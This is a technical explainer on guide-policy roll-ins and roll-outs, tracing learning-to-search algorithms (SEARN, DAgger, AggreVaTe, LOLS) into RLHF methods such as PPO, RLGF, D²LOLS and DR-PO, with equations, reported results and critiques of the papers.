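# Guide-Policy Roll-ins and Roll-outs in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

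## Learning to search, and what RLHF had in common with it

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring function rates them, and the training procedure shifts the model towards those that scored well. Normally the model in training writes the whole answer. In guide-policy methods, a second model, the guide, writes either the beginning or the end. The beginning, or roll-in, determines the situations in which the model practises. The end, or roll-out, completes the answer so that the scoring function can rate it.

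The scheme predates large language models. It comes from learning to search, a family of methods that researchers in language processing and robotics developed from the 2000s onward for tasks such as tagging the words of a sentence or parsing its grammar. In 2023, a group based mainly at Cornell University applied it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training used for ChatGPT.

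A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next decision based on what has come before, so a language model is a policy over next tokens. The learner, written $\pi$, is the policy being trained. The guide, written $\pi^g$, is a second policy, usually fixed. A state is all the information a policy has when it makes a decision, which consists of the input and the decisions so far.

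### The trouble with correct prefixes

Learning to search deals with structured prediction problems, whose answers have many interdependent parts. For example, a part-of-speech tagger given "John saw Mary" must produce noun, verb, noun. It can work from left to right, using each tag as evidence for the next. The obvious way to train it is to supply the correct earlier tags and reward it for producing the correct next one. In use, however, the tagger must rely on its own earlier tags, which may contain mistakes, and it was never trained on earlier tags that did.

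This can go very wrong. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, report a theorem of Matti Kääriäinen about chains of two-valued labels. On some chains, a classifier that errs at rate $\epsilon$ when it gets correct previous labels will make, on its own output, an average of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tfrac12\big(1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}\big)$$

mistakes over $T$ labels. At an error rate of 1 per cent and a hundred labels, that is about 29 mistakes where one might have expected one. A chain in which each label depends on the one before it behaves like this: a single slip inverts everything that follows, until another slip inverts it back. For imitation in general, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put the worst case at about $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes, because one error can take the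 learner into states that no demonstration covered.

Training a parser also requires working out which decision caused an error. *Learning to Search for Dependencies* (Chang, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to do this by experiment. A policy builds an output up to a chosen position, where the method tries a different decision. A policy then finishes the output, and the method compares its loss against the right answer with the loss of the original. If the switch lowers the loss by 0.2, the result is a training example that favors the other decision in that state by that amount.

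The recipe leaves open which policy starts an output and which one completes it, and these are separate choices. The roll-in policy determines which states appear in training, while the roll-out policy determines how good a decision appears to be, since a strong policy may recover from a decision that a weaker one can't. Much of the history of learning to search consists of changes to one or the other.

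### SEARN, DAgger and AggreVaTe

SEARN, the algorithm of Daumé and colleagues, starts with a guide that has access to the correct answers in the training data and serves as the first policy. Such a guide is trivial for tagging because it only has to output the correct tag for the next word, whatever the earlier tags were. In each iteration, the current policy labels every training example. At each state along the way, SEARN tries every available action, has the current policy complete the output, and records how much more loss each action leads to than the best one. It then trains a classifier on these differences. The next policy is a mixture that, independently at each decision, follows the new classifier with probability $\beta$ and the old policy otherwise. After enough iterations, the guide's share of the mixture is negligible, and SEARN discards the guide.

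So the same mixture does both the roll-in and the roll-out, and it must shift slowly from guide to learner. The analysis uses $\beta = 1/T^3$, which Daumé and colleagues call pessimistic; in practice they chose $\beta$ by a search on held-out data. They also describe a way to reduce the computation needed for roll-outs. For many tasks, one can directly compute the loss that the guide would incur from a given state, without simulation, and on easy problems this worked about as well as real completions by the current policy.

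DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") no longer returned a stochastic mixture as the final policy, and its basic form has no roll-outs. Ross and colleagues had the guide demonstrate once and trained a policy to imitate it. They then let that policy act, recorded what the guide would have done in each state the policy reached, added these records to the dataset, and retrained on everything. The policy thus learns from the guide's corrections in states that its own mistakes led to.

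In their test on a kart-racing game, a human drove the demonstration laps on a track with no barriers. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained almost no examples of recovering from a bad position. With DAgger, the kart did not fall off at all after 15 iterations. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the plain imitator tended to get stuck right up against obstacles. Its guide, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so the imitator had no data on what to do there. The effect was smaller in handwriting recognition, because only one input, the previous letter, depends on earlier output. A classifier got 82% of characters correct when it read each letter alone, 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. An undiluted form of SEARN did about as well as DAgger on this task.

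DAgger treats all disagreements with the guide alike, and Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, explain why that is a mistake with a car near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert simply holds the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that minimises disagreement might therefore settle on driving off. Their algorithm AggreVaTe ("aggregate values to imitate") records consequences instead:

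1. The learner acts until a randomly chosen time $t$.
2. It takes some exploratory action $a$ in the state $s$ it has reached.
3. The guide takes over and continues to the end.
4. The total cost from $t$ onward becomes the label for taking $a$ in $s$.

The learner then trains to pick actions with a low cost-to-go, which is the expected cost from the current state to the end if the guide chooses all later actions. AggreVaTe thus combines a learner roll-in with a guide roll-out. SEARN, as specified, used the current mixture of policies for the roll-out. In practice, its users had mostly substituted the guide's cost, so Ross and Bagnell could present their analysis as a justification for doing so.

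AggreVaTe needs more runs than DAgger, because a whole run may yield only one number, while DAgger collects a label at every step. It also has a failure that recurs whenever a guide finishes the run. Suppose a short road between cliffs and a long, safe road both lead to the goal, and the expert can drive the short road but the learner cannot. Guide roll-outs make the short road look better, so the learner heads for it and eventually falls off. The learner may be well able to take the long road, but training steers it away from that road. For such cases, Ross and Bagnell proposed the reverse, NRPI ("no-regret policy iteration"), in which the learner starts from the expert's states and finishes the run itself. NRPI is an early form of the guide roll-in.

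### LOLS and the grid of 2015

All these algorithms are designed to do nearly as well as the guide, which is a good target when the guide has access to the correct answers. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) describes a website whose layout comes from an existing rule-based program. The program can act as a guide, but a learner that only matches it is useless because the owner already has the program.

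Their algorithm, LOLS ("locally optimal learning to search"), rolls in with the learner and tries every action at each position. To finish each output, it uses the guide with probability $\beta$ and the learner otherwise. Unlike in SEARN, the chosen policy writes the whole completion. The paper's text describes drawing the policy once per training example, but its pseudo-code draws again for every completion. The experiments used $\beta = 0.5$, and Chang and colleagues found that the exact value made little difference.

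The case for learner roll-ins with mixed roll-outs rests on the problems with the alternatives. If the guide rolls in, the states are unrealistically good, and the learner gets no practice after its own mistakes. If the guide always does the roll-out, an action can look good only because the guide knows what to do next. In the paper's counterexample, a small version of the two-roads problem, the learner cannot tell two later states apart, but the guide acts differently in them. Guide roll-outs then slightly favour one action when the opposite action would be far better for the learner. If the learner does both the roll-in and the roll-out, the guide contributes nothing and the task becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, a much harder problem according to the paper. The aim is a policy that either clearly beats the guide, or competes with it and cannot gain much by changing any one decision.

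They then tested every combination in the grid. The most informative results came from dependency parsing, in which the program links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. The optimal guide always moved towards the best tree still reachable. The suboptimal guide made the right move when it was obvious and an arbitrary legal one otherwise. The bad guide made arbitrary legal moves throughout. Scores are the percentage of words attached to the correct parent.

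| Guide | Who rolls in | Guide finishes | Mixture finishes | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Guide | 87.2 | 89.7 | 88.2 |
| Optimal | Learner | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | Guide | 83.3 | 87.2 | 81.6 |
| Suboptimal | Learner | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | Guide | 68.7 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Bad | Learner | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

With learner roll-ins and an optimal guide, guide roll-outs and mixed roll-outs score about the same. As the guide gets worse, the score with guide roll-outs falls from 90.7 to 75.8, while the score with mixed roll-outs falls by about one point. SEARN scored 84.0, 81.1 and 63.4 with the three guides.

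When the learner does both the roll-in and the roll-out, the guide plays no part, so the table's three scores for that setting should be the same. They are 86.9, 86.8 and 87.5. The differences are presumably run-to-run variation, which would make gaps well under a point too small to interpret. The mixture's lead over learner-only training with a bad guide, 89.4 against 87.5, is larger than this variation, but the 0.2-point gap between guide and mixed roll-outs under the optimal guide is not.

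The other two tasks are less informative. On a classification problem built from network-intrusion data, the average cost with learner roll-ins was 0.266 or 0.267, regardless of the guide's quality or which policy did the roll-outs. The cost rose only with guide roll-ins, reaching 1.67 when a bad guide also did the roll-outs. On part-of-speech tagging, which had only an optimal guide, guide roll-outs reached 95.6% accuracy against 94.1% for mixed roll-outs, and the choice of roll-in hardly mattered.

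Chang and colleagues summarise their results a little too strongly. They write that rolling in with the guide is always bad, but in parsing with the optimal guide and learner roll-outs, guide roll-ins scored 88.2 and learner roll-ins 86.9. They also write that LOLS beat SEARN on all tasks, but on tagging SEARN scored 94.88% and LOLS 94.13%. The parsing results do support their main finding, that roll-outs should use the guide when it is optimal and a mixture of guide and learner when it is poor.

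### Gradients and neural networks

The methods up to this point turn each decision into a classification problem with costs. That suited the linear classifiers of the time. For neural networks one would rather have a gradient, a direction in which to nudge millions of parameters at once. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, supplied one. Their AggreVaTeD (the last D is for "differentiable") keeps AggreVaTe's division of labour and updates the learner's parameters $\theta$ along

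$$\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_t}\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\;Q^{g}_t(s_t,a),$$

where $H$ is the number of decisions, the states $s_t$ come from roll-ins, and $Q^g_t(s_t,a)$ is the expected cost of taking $a$ and letting the guide finish. Each step against this gradient lowers the probability of actions that are expensive under the guide. Subtracting the guide's average cost at the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. There is no growing dataset to store, unlike in DAgger and AggreVaTe. In the general version the guide may also take individual steps of the roll-in, with a probability that decays to zero.

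On simulated control tasks, the learner beat imperfect guides by 25% in balancing a pole on a cart and by 5.4% in two-legged walking, and it reached 97% of the guide's level in one-legged hopping. These figures describe the best policy found so far in training, which makes any method look somewhat better than it is. The result on a swinging-arm task with short episodes is more interesting. A randomly initialised network almost never reaches the goal there, so ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from, and it failed to improve at all in 6 of 10 trials. When the guide finishes each attempt, some attempts earn reward from the start of training.

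Sun and colleagues also trained a parser for handwritten algebra, a sequence task closer to language. AggreVaTeD scored 0.924, compared with 0.813 for supervised learning with the same kind of network, 0.826 for reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, and 0.256 for reinforcement learning from scratch. The reported spreads are around 0.1, so AggreVaTeD's lead over the two better baselines is less certain than the averages suggest, but reinforcement learning clearly did far worse without a good starting point.

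*SEARNN* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues, 2017) extended learning to search to text. It trained recurrent neural networks, the standard sequence models before transformers. These networks usually learned by "teacher forcing", which conditions each prediction on the correct preceding words. Leblond and colleagues point out that this is a guide roll-in. SEARNN adds roll-outs, which teacher forcing lacks. At each position, it forces every possible token in turn, has a policy complete the sequence, and compares the result with the correct answer using the measure applied at test time. With learner roll-ins and half-and-half mixed roll-outs, the error in reading handwritten words fell from 2.8% to 1.0%.

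The method requires one completion for every token at every position. For handwriting, with 26 letters and words of up to 15, that is at most 390 completions per example. The German-to-English translation task had an output vocabulary of 22,822 words, so a 25-word sentence would need about 570,000. The researchers therefore sampled 25 candidate tokens per position, and BLEU (a measure of overlap with a human translation) still rose 2 points over ordinary training, from 24.8 to 26.8. With dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting, the gain shrank to 0.8 points.

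Translation was also an exception to the 2015 rule. Learner roll-ins worked badly, so Leblond and colleagues went back to correct prefixes. They offer two possible reasons, though their experiment does not show which is right. Their guide may have been too weak to give a useful signal from a poor prefix, or optimisation may be harder from the learner's own prefixes.

### RLHF in brief

RLHF developed separately from learning to search. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already had the main parts. It starts from a trained language model, collects human choices between alternative outputs, fits a reward model to those choices, and then trains the language model to score well on the reward model. Today the starting point is usually an SFT model, which has had supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The reward model is typically a language model with its output layer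 replaced, so that it gives a single number for a prompt and a complete answer. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes the common practice of fitting the reward model to pairs of answers to the same prompt, so that the preferred answer gets the higher number.

In the notation of *Generative Reward Models* (2024), lightly simplified, the training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

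Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer from the learner and $r$ is the reward model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the learner's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized, and is unrelated to the mixing rate in LOLS. The penalty is needed because a reward model has learned from a limited range of texts, and its scores are unreliable for texts unlike those. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05, and a lower one of 0.0325 for its largest reward models, which benefited from a weaker penalty.

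The algorithm that did the optimising was in most cases PPO, proximal policy optimisation, which *DMoERM* (2024) calls the standard choice for this kind of fine-tuning. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for robotics simulations and video games. PPO collects a batch of actions from the current policy, estimates for each action whether it did better or worse than usual, and takes several gradient steps on the batch. The danger is that several steps on the same data push the policy too far. PPO therefore maximises

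$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the better-or-worse estimate, $\rho_t$ says how much more probable the action has become since the batch was collected, and $\epsilon$ is now a clipping range, commonly 0.2. Take a good token that had probability 0.10. Raising it to 0.12 increases the objective; raising it further brings nothing. On seven simulated control tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. Without any limit the average was −0.39. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still gives PPO in this form as the method to improve on.

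Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty in place of clipping, with somewhat worse results. That penalty measures the distance from the policy just before the current update, which changes during training, whereas the RLHF penalty uses a fixed model as its reference.

PPO and learning to search both draw on conservative policy iteration, a 2002 algorithm by Sham Kakade and John Langford. The quantity that PPO clips, $\rho_t\hat A_t$, goes back to that algorithm, and the central proof for SEARN largely follows the same work. Langford also co-authored SEARN and LOLS.

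### Writing text as a decision process

Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, set the two traditions in one notation. (This is Jonathan Chang of Cornell; the first author of the LOLS paper is Kai-Wei Chang.) The state after $h$ tokens is the prompt plus those tokens,

$$s_h=(x,a_0,a_1,\dots,a_{h-1}),$$

and an action is the choice of the next token. The value of a state is the total reward that a policy can expect from there to the end, at most $H$ tokens in all:

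$$V^{\pi}(s_h)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H}R(s_{h'})\,\Big|\,s_h\Big].$$

In RLHF the reward model scores only complete answers. Leaving the KL penalty aside, $V^\pi(s)$ is then just the average score of the answers that $\pi$ would produce by carrying on from $s$. The value of a particular token, and its advantage over the policy's average behaviour, are

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=R(s)+V^{\pi}(s'),\qquad A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s),$$

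where $s'$ is $s$ with the token $a$ added. If half a summary would on average end up with a score of 0.6, and the average drops to 0.4 once the next word is "not", then "not" has an advantage of −0.2 at that point. The superscript matters a good deal. $A^{\pi}$ supposes that the learner writes the rest, and $A^{\pi^g}$ that the guide does; the same word can be good under one and bad under the other. The sign also flips between the two literatures, since learning to search mostly minimises cost and RLHF maximises reward.

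PPO does not measure these quantities by completing the text from every state. It trains a value network, a further model that predicts $V^\pi$ from the text so far, and compares the predictions before and after each token:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward received at that step, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Generalised advantage estimation, the usual method, computes $\hat A_t$ by summing the current and later $\delta$ terms with shrinking weights. A value network takes far less compute than SEARNN's completions, but its predictions can be wrong in ways that an actual completion cannot.

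Two properties distinguish text generation from most other reinforcement learning problems. The effect of an action is known exactly, because choosing a token only appends it to the text. Resetting is also easy. A language model can restart from the fortieth word of an answer if it is given the first forty words, whoever wrote them, whereas it is hard to put a walking robot back into the middle of a particular stumble. Learning to search had always relied on both properties.

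Learning to search and RLHF use some of the same terms differently. In learning to search, "reference policy" means the guide, the policy that generates part of the output or specifies the next action; older papers also call it the expert, the oracle or the initial policy. In RLHF, "reference policy" or "reference model" means the frozen model in the KL penalty, which only supplies probabilities for text the learner has generated. The terms "guide policy" and "KL reference model" keep the two roles distinct, which is necessary even when the same SFT model fills both. RLHF papers also often use "rollout" for a whole sampled answer, while in learning to search it means only the completion from a given state.

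In these terms, as Chang and colleagues point out, PPO is a learner roll-in followed by a learner roll-out. The learner trains on its own prefixes, which removes the mismatch that motivated SEARN and DAgger. But the 2015 grid labels this cell plain reinforcement learning, where the guide contributes nothing. That is slightly too strong for RLHF, because the learner begins as a copy of the SFT model and so inherits its abilities. After the first update, though, the SFT model serves only as an anchor for the KL penalty. PPO never uses it to begin or finish a text, even though it is already loaded and able to generate one.

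## How a guide policy was built into PPO

Chang and colleagues' suite of algorithms, RLGF ("reinforcement learning with guided feedback"), keeps PPO's training loop but uses that idle model to generate some of the text that goes into it. The four algorithms are PPO++, AggreVaTeD, LOLS and D²LOLS. Three of these names come from learning to search, though the procedures have changed a good deal. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) then added DR-PO, which replaces the live guide with partial texts from a dataset.

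The guide was the SFT model in nearly all the 2023 experiments. In one, the guide was GPT-3 and the learner was the much smaller GPT-2. The training code uses only the guide's text, not its probabilities, so a commercial model that returns only text can serve as the guide.

### One loop, two places for a guide

An iteration of the general scheme runs like this:

1. The roll-in policy writes a whole answer to a prompt from the dataset.
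2. The training code picks a position in that answer and drops everything after it.
3. The roll-out policy writes on from that position to the end, and the scoring function rates the finished answer.
4. A value network trains on a batch of such answers and yields an advantage for each token.
5. The learner takes several gradient steps on PPO's clipped objective with those advantages.

On one of the 2023 tasks, the model continues a film review for 48 tokens and a classifier scores how positive the continuation is. If the cut falls after 20 tokens, the roll-out policy writes the other 28, and the last 28 tokens of the roll-in go to waste. (An implementation could avoid the waste by choosing the cut first.)

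The methods differ in who does which part, and so in which advantage reaches the loss:

| Method | Who rolls in | Who rolls out | Advantage in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Learner | Learner | $A^{\pi}$ |
| PPO++ | Guide mixed with learner | Learner | $A^{\pi}$ |
| AggreVaTeD | Mostly learner | Guide | $A^{\pi^g}$ |
| LOLS | As in PPO++ and AggreVaTeD, both at every iteration | Learner for one batch, guide for the other | Weighted sum of the two |
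| D²LOLS | As in AggreVaTeD, later as in PPO++ | Guide, later learner | $A^{\pi^g}$, later $A^{\pi}$ |
| DR-PO | A text from a dataset | Learner | $A^{\pi}$ |

In the 2023 summarisation runs, the same SFT model was both the guide and the learner's starting point. At the first update, learner and guide are therefore the same policy, $A^{\pi}$ equals $A^{\pi^g}$, and every method in the table except DR-PO is equivalent to PPO. These methods diverge only as training changes the learner while the guide stays fixed. PPO++ then still supplies openings like the SFT model's, and AggreVaTeD still scores tokens by how well the SFT model would have completed the text. Such a guide contains no information that the learner lacked at the start. The case is different when GPT-3 guides GPT-2, or when an SFT model guides a learner that starts from the raw pretrained model, as in some of the film-review runs.

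### PPO++: the guide starts, the learner finishes

PPO++ rolls in with the mixture $\beta\pi^g+(1-\beta)\pi$. The learner then completes the answer, the value network learns $V^{\pi}$ from the results, and the PPO update follows as usual. Ross and Bagnell's NRPI splits roll-in and roll-out in the same way but uses its own update instead of a PPO step. Chang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.6 for summarisation and to 0.2 for film reviews and CommonGen, a task of writing a sentence that contains a few given words.

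One can read "mixture" in two ways. The code might toss a coin at every token, or once for a whole opening. The pseudo-code fits either, but the paper's theoretical section describes the starting states as

$$\mu_{\mathrm{mix}}=(1-\beta)\,\mu+\beta\,d^{\pi^g},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of bare prompts and $d^{\pi^g}$ is the distribution of partial texts that the guide produces. That is one toss per answer. At $\beta=0.2$, about 80 answers in 100 are ordinary PPO samples and 20 start partway through something the guide wrote. With a toss at every token, the learner would write a 20-token opening entirely by itself only about 1 per cent of the time ($0.8^{20}\approx 0.012$), so nearly every opening would be a patchwork of the two models.

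The guide's openings help the learner explore. Suppose the learner's film reviews always start with a complaint. The learner then gets no practice at continuing a review that has turned favorable, and the value network's predictions for such reviews are unreliable because it has not been trained on any. Guide roll-ins start the learner partway through favorable reviews, so it learns to continue them and the value network learns that they score well. The value network's training then helps the learner reach favorable reviews without the guide. When the learner happens to write a token that turns an ordinary sample favorable, the predicted score jumps and the token gets a positive advantage.

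Chang and colleagues also claim that the ordinary PPO share ensures that PPO++ in practice "never underperforms default PPO". But this share offers only weak protection, because the remaining answers go into the same batch and can move the parameters in the wrong direction, for example if the guide's openings are unlike anything the learner will ever write.

### AggreVaTeD with a PPO loss

AggreVaTeD swaps the roles. The opening comes mostly from the learner, the guide finishes, and the value network is now a model of the guide: it predicts $V^{\pi^g}$, the score to expect if the guide takes over from a given partial text. The learner then takes PPO steps with $A^{\pi^g}$ in place of $A^{\pi}$. The objective behind this, at iteration $t$, is to increase

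$$\ell_t(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t}\Big[\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi^g}(s,a)\Big],$$

where $d_t$ is the distribution of states that the current learner reaches. In words: in those states, put more probability on tokens from which the guide would do better than it usually does from there. Sun and colleagues had the same aim in 2017, without PPO's clipping. Their guide's share of the roll-in could fade over training, whereas the 2023 pseudo-code has a constant $\beta$.

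Because the guide never changes, the value network always has the same quantity to learn, and only the states change as the learner's openings change. In PPO and PPO++, the network has to estimate the value of a policy that changes with every update. A fixed target is convenient, but it comes with the two-roads problem from the driving example, where the learner can pick up openings that only the guide can finish.

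The paper defines the mixing rate $\beta$ inconsistently. In the first version's pseudo-code, AggreVaTeD rolls in with $\beta\pi+(1-\beta)\pi^g$, so $\beta$ is the learner's share. In that version's prose, $\beta$ is the guide's share, and the discussion of results treats $\beta=0.8$ as a high level of interaction with the guide. In the November 2023 version, $\beta$ is the guide's share in the AggreVaTeD pseudo-code but still the learner's in the matching line of the LOLS pseudo-code.

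The reported settings, 0.8 for film reviews and CommonGen and 1.0 for summarisation, are ambiguous. A value of 0.8 could mean that the learner begins 80% of the answers, or only 20%. Under the second reading, a value of 1.0 would be odd, because the guide would write every answer in full and the batch would contain no text by the learner. Under the first, 1.0 is standard AggreVaTe, with a learner roll-in and a guide roll-out. The setting is therefore more likely to be the learner's share, at least for summarisation, but this is inferred from which reading makes sense. Anyone who wants to reproduce the film-review results should probably try both.

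### LOLS and D²LOLS

LOLS does the work of both methods at every iteration. It collects one batch in the manner of PPO++ and fits a value network for the learner, then collects another in the manner of AggreVaTeD and fits a value network for the guide. A single PPO update follows, with the advantage

$$\alpha A^{\pi}(s,a)+(1-\alpha)A^{\pi^g}(s,a).$$

In 2023, Chang and colleagues used $\alpha=0.8$, which gives the learner four times the guide's weight. The 2015 version of LOLS randomly chose whether the guide or the learner completed each output. If the guide is chosen with probability $\beta$, the expected value is $\beta Q^{\pi^g}+(1-\beta)Q^{\pi}$, so the random choice is equivalent in expectation to a weighted sum. LOLS gave the guide and the learner equal weight.

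Adding two advantages also requires having both for the same token in the same state, but the two batches contain different texts. The guide's value network could supply the missing advantages for the learner's batch by estimating the value of each text before and after each token, and the learner's value network could do the same for the other batch. The pseudo-code does not include this step.

D²LOLS ("direct and differentiable" LOLS) is simpler than LOLS. It runs AggreVaTeD for a fixed number of iterations, then switches to PPO++ for the rest. On film reviews, it switched after 20 of 100 iterations. For CommonGen, the later version of the paper reports a switch after 200 iterations, and the step counts imply a total of 500. Chang and colleagues reuse the symbol $\alpha$ from LOLS for the switching time, but a larger $\alpha$ means more use of the guide in D²LOLS and less in LOLS.

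For example, a learner summarising a forum post has written "The poster left his job", and the next token might be "because". The guide's completions score 0.6 on average without this token and 0.7 with it, since the guide usually gets the reason right. The learner's completions average 0.4 without it and 0.3 with it, since the learner tends to make a reason up. The token therefore has an advantage of +0.1 if the guide completes the summary and −0.1 if the learner does.

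- PPO and PPO++ use −0.1 and make "because" less likely.
- AggreVaTeD uses +0.1 and makes it more likely.
- LOLS with $\alpha=0.8$ uses $0.8\times(-0.1)+0.2\times 0.1=-0.06$, a weaker push in PPO's direction. With $\alpha=0.5$ the two would cancel and the token would get no push at all.
- D²LOLS uses +0.1 for the first stretch of training and −0.1 afterwards.

The order of the two phases matters because the learner's numbers change during training. If all the numbers stayed fixed, a D²LOLS run with 20 iterations of AggreVaTeD and 80 of PPO++ would average −0.06, exactly what LOLS applies at each step. During AggreVaTeD, the learner writes "because" more often, so it spends more time in the states that follow, where it learns from the guide's advantages which reasons hold up. By the time of the switch, its own completions after "because" may average 0.7, in which case PPO++ would not discourage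 the word. Under LOLS, the signal is negative from the start, so the learner writes "because" less and less and gets little practice at what comes next.

If the learner is too weak to get the reason right, its advantage is still −0.1 when D²LOLS switches to PPO++, which then undoes the habit. D²LOLS has wasted 20 iterations on this token, but the learner ends up with a choice it can follow through on. AggreVaTeD alone would never undo the habit. Chang and colleagues regard the conflict between the two advantages as the weak point of LOLS, whose guarantee needs an extra assumption to rule it out.

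The example slightly favors D²LOLS. Twenty iterations may be too few for the learner to learn the continuation well, and the algorithm doesn't check whether it has. It switches at a preset time for all tokens, including those where the guide and learner disagree most.

### From tried alternatives to a value network

The largest change since 2015 is in how the algorithms evaluate each token. The earlier LOLS compared every possible action at a position directly, holding everything before it fixed. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so doing this for a 48-token review would take about 2.4 million completions. Sampling only 25 candidates per position, as SEARNN did, would still take 1,200.

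RLGF takes one token per state and one completion, as PPO does, and relies on the value network for the comparison. A token counts as good if the text turned out better than the network had predicted. This takes far less computation but is far noisier. Suppose completions from one state vary in score with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one token is truly better than another by 0.1. One completion of each is almost no evidence of which is better, and reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 takes 32 of each. The value network avoids the need for so many completions by pooling evidence from many similar texts, which works to the extent that it identifies similar texts accurately. An error of 0.1 in one of its predictions is enough to erase the advantage in the "because" example.

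Dropping the enumeration also removed the guarantee that unlikely actions would be tried. Learning to search tests actions whether or not the learner would have chosen them, and AggreVaTe took an explicit exploratory action before the guide took over. Chang and colleagues mention a "one-step deviation action" at the restart point when describing their framework, but none of their pseudo-code includes it. If the learner samples that token as usual, a token to which it gives almost no probability will almost never be tried, however well the guide could have continued from it.

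The pseudo-code also gives little detail on which tokens the PPO loss trains. PPO's formula is meant for tokens that the learner generated, but here the guide generates some of the answer's tokens. For PPO++, the sensible rule is to train on the learner's completion and treat any opening by the guide as part of the prompt. For AggreVaTeD, it is to train on the opening, which the learner generates, and use the guide's completion only to score it. The objective $\ell_t$ above supports this, because it averages over tokens drawn from $\pi$.

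Generalised advantage estimation complicates the use of AggreVaTeD, however, because it credits each token with part of the later changes in predicted score. With the film-review settings ($\gamma=0.99$ and a decay factor of 0.95), a change ten tokens later still has 54 per cent of its full weight. The guide writes everything after the learner's last token before the cut, so the estimate for that token is of $A^{\pi^g}$, as intended. For a token ten places earlier, the next several changes reflect the learner's own choices. Its estimate therefore also depends on how well the learner continued, an influence AggreVaTeD was supposed to remove. Training only on the learner's last token before the cut would avoid this, but would use only a small fraction of the text.

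If the guide's tokens were included in the loss, PPO would still run. Its ratio compares the learner's current probability for a token with its earlier one, and both can be computed for tokens the guide wrote. The update would make the learner more likely to repeat the guide's words from answers that scored well and less likely to repeat those from answers that scored badly. This would be a form of imitation, perhaps a useful one, but it would not be the AggreVaTeD algorithm.

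The group released its code as TRIL (*Transformers Reinforcement and Imitation Learning Library*), which lists all four RLGF algorithms as supported. Its README covers installation, tasks and configuration, but not masking, i.e. which tokens the loss leaves out. Including only learner tokens in the loss is the reading that fits the mathematics, but no published statement confirms it.

Some human-written tokens do receive gradient in another way. In the November 2023 version, the training objective also includes a supervised term, with weight 0.1, for the likelihood of the dataset's reference texts. The PPO baseline has the same term with the same weight, so the term cannot by itself explain a difference between PPO and the guided methods.

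### DR-PO: a dataset in place of the guide

If the guide only ever writes openings, it need not be running at all. A stock of finished texts will serve, because any of them can be cut at any point. DR-PO is built on this observation. It starts by fitting a reward model in the usual way. Then, for every sample in a batch:

1. The training code draws a text from a second dataset, which needs no preference labels, and a random position in it.
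2. The learner receives the prompt and the text up to that position, and writes the rest.
3. For each new token, the code records the reward and the log ratio $\ln\big(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(a\mid s)\big)$, which serves as the KL penalty.

The batch then goes to a policy optimiser, which was PPO in the experiments. As an example of the penalty's size, if the learner gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the SFT model gives it 0.1, the log ratio is 0.69. At the coefficient of 0.05 used for summarisation, the penalty lowers the token's reward by about 0.035.

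DR-PO's pseudo-code specifies which tokens contribute to the gradient, which the 2023 pseudo-code left unclear. Only tokens from the restart onward enter the batch, so the loss trains the learner only on tokens it generated, not on the borrowed prefix.

If the dataset holds samples from the SFT model, DR-PO is PPO++ with $\beta=1$ and roll-ins generated in advance. Chang and colleagues point this out in their 2024 paper, and add that where restarts are impossible, as with real robots, one can run the SFT policy live to reach the same kind of state. Their theory assumes SFT samples throughout, but their summarisation experiments restart from summaries that people wrote, so in practice the guide was a group of human writers. A person may start a summary in a way that the SFT model would hardly ever produce. This helps if the person writes better, but it is a concern if the learner never reaches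 such a state by itself.

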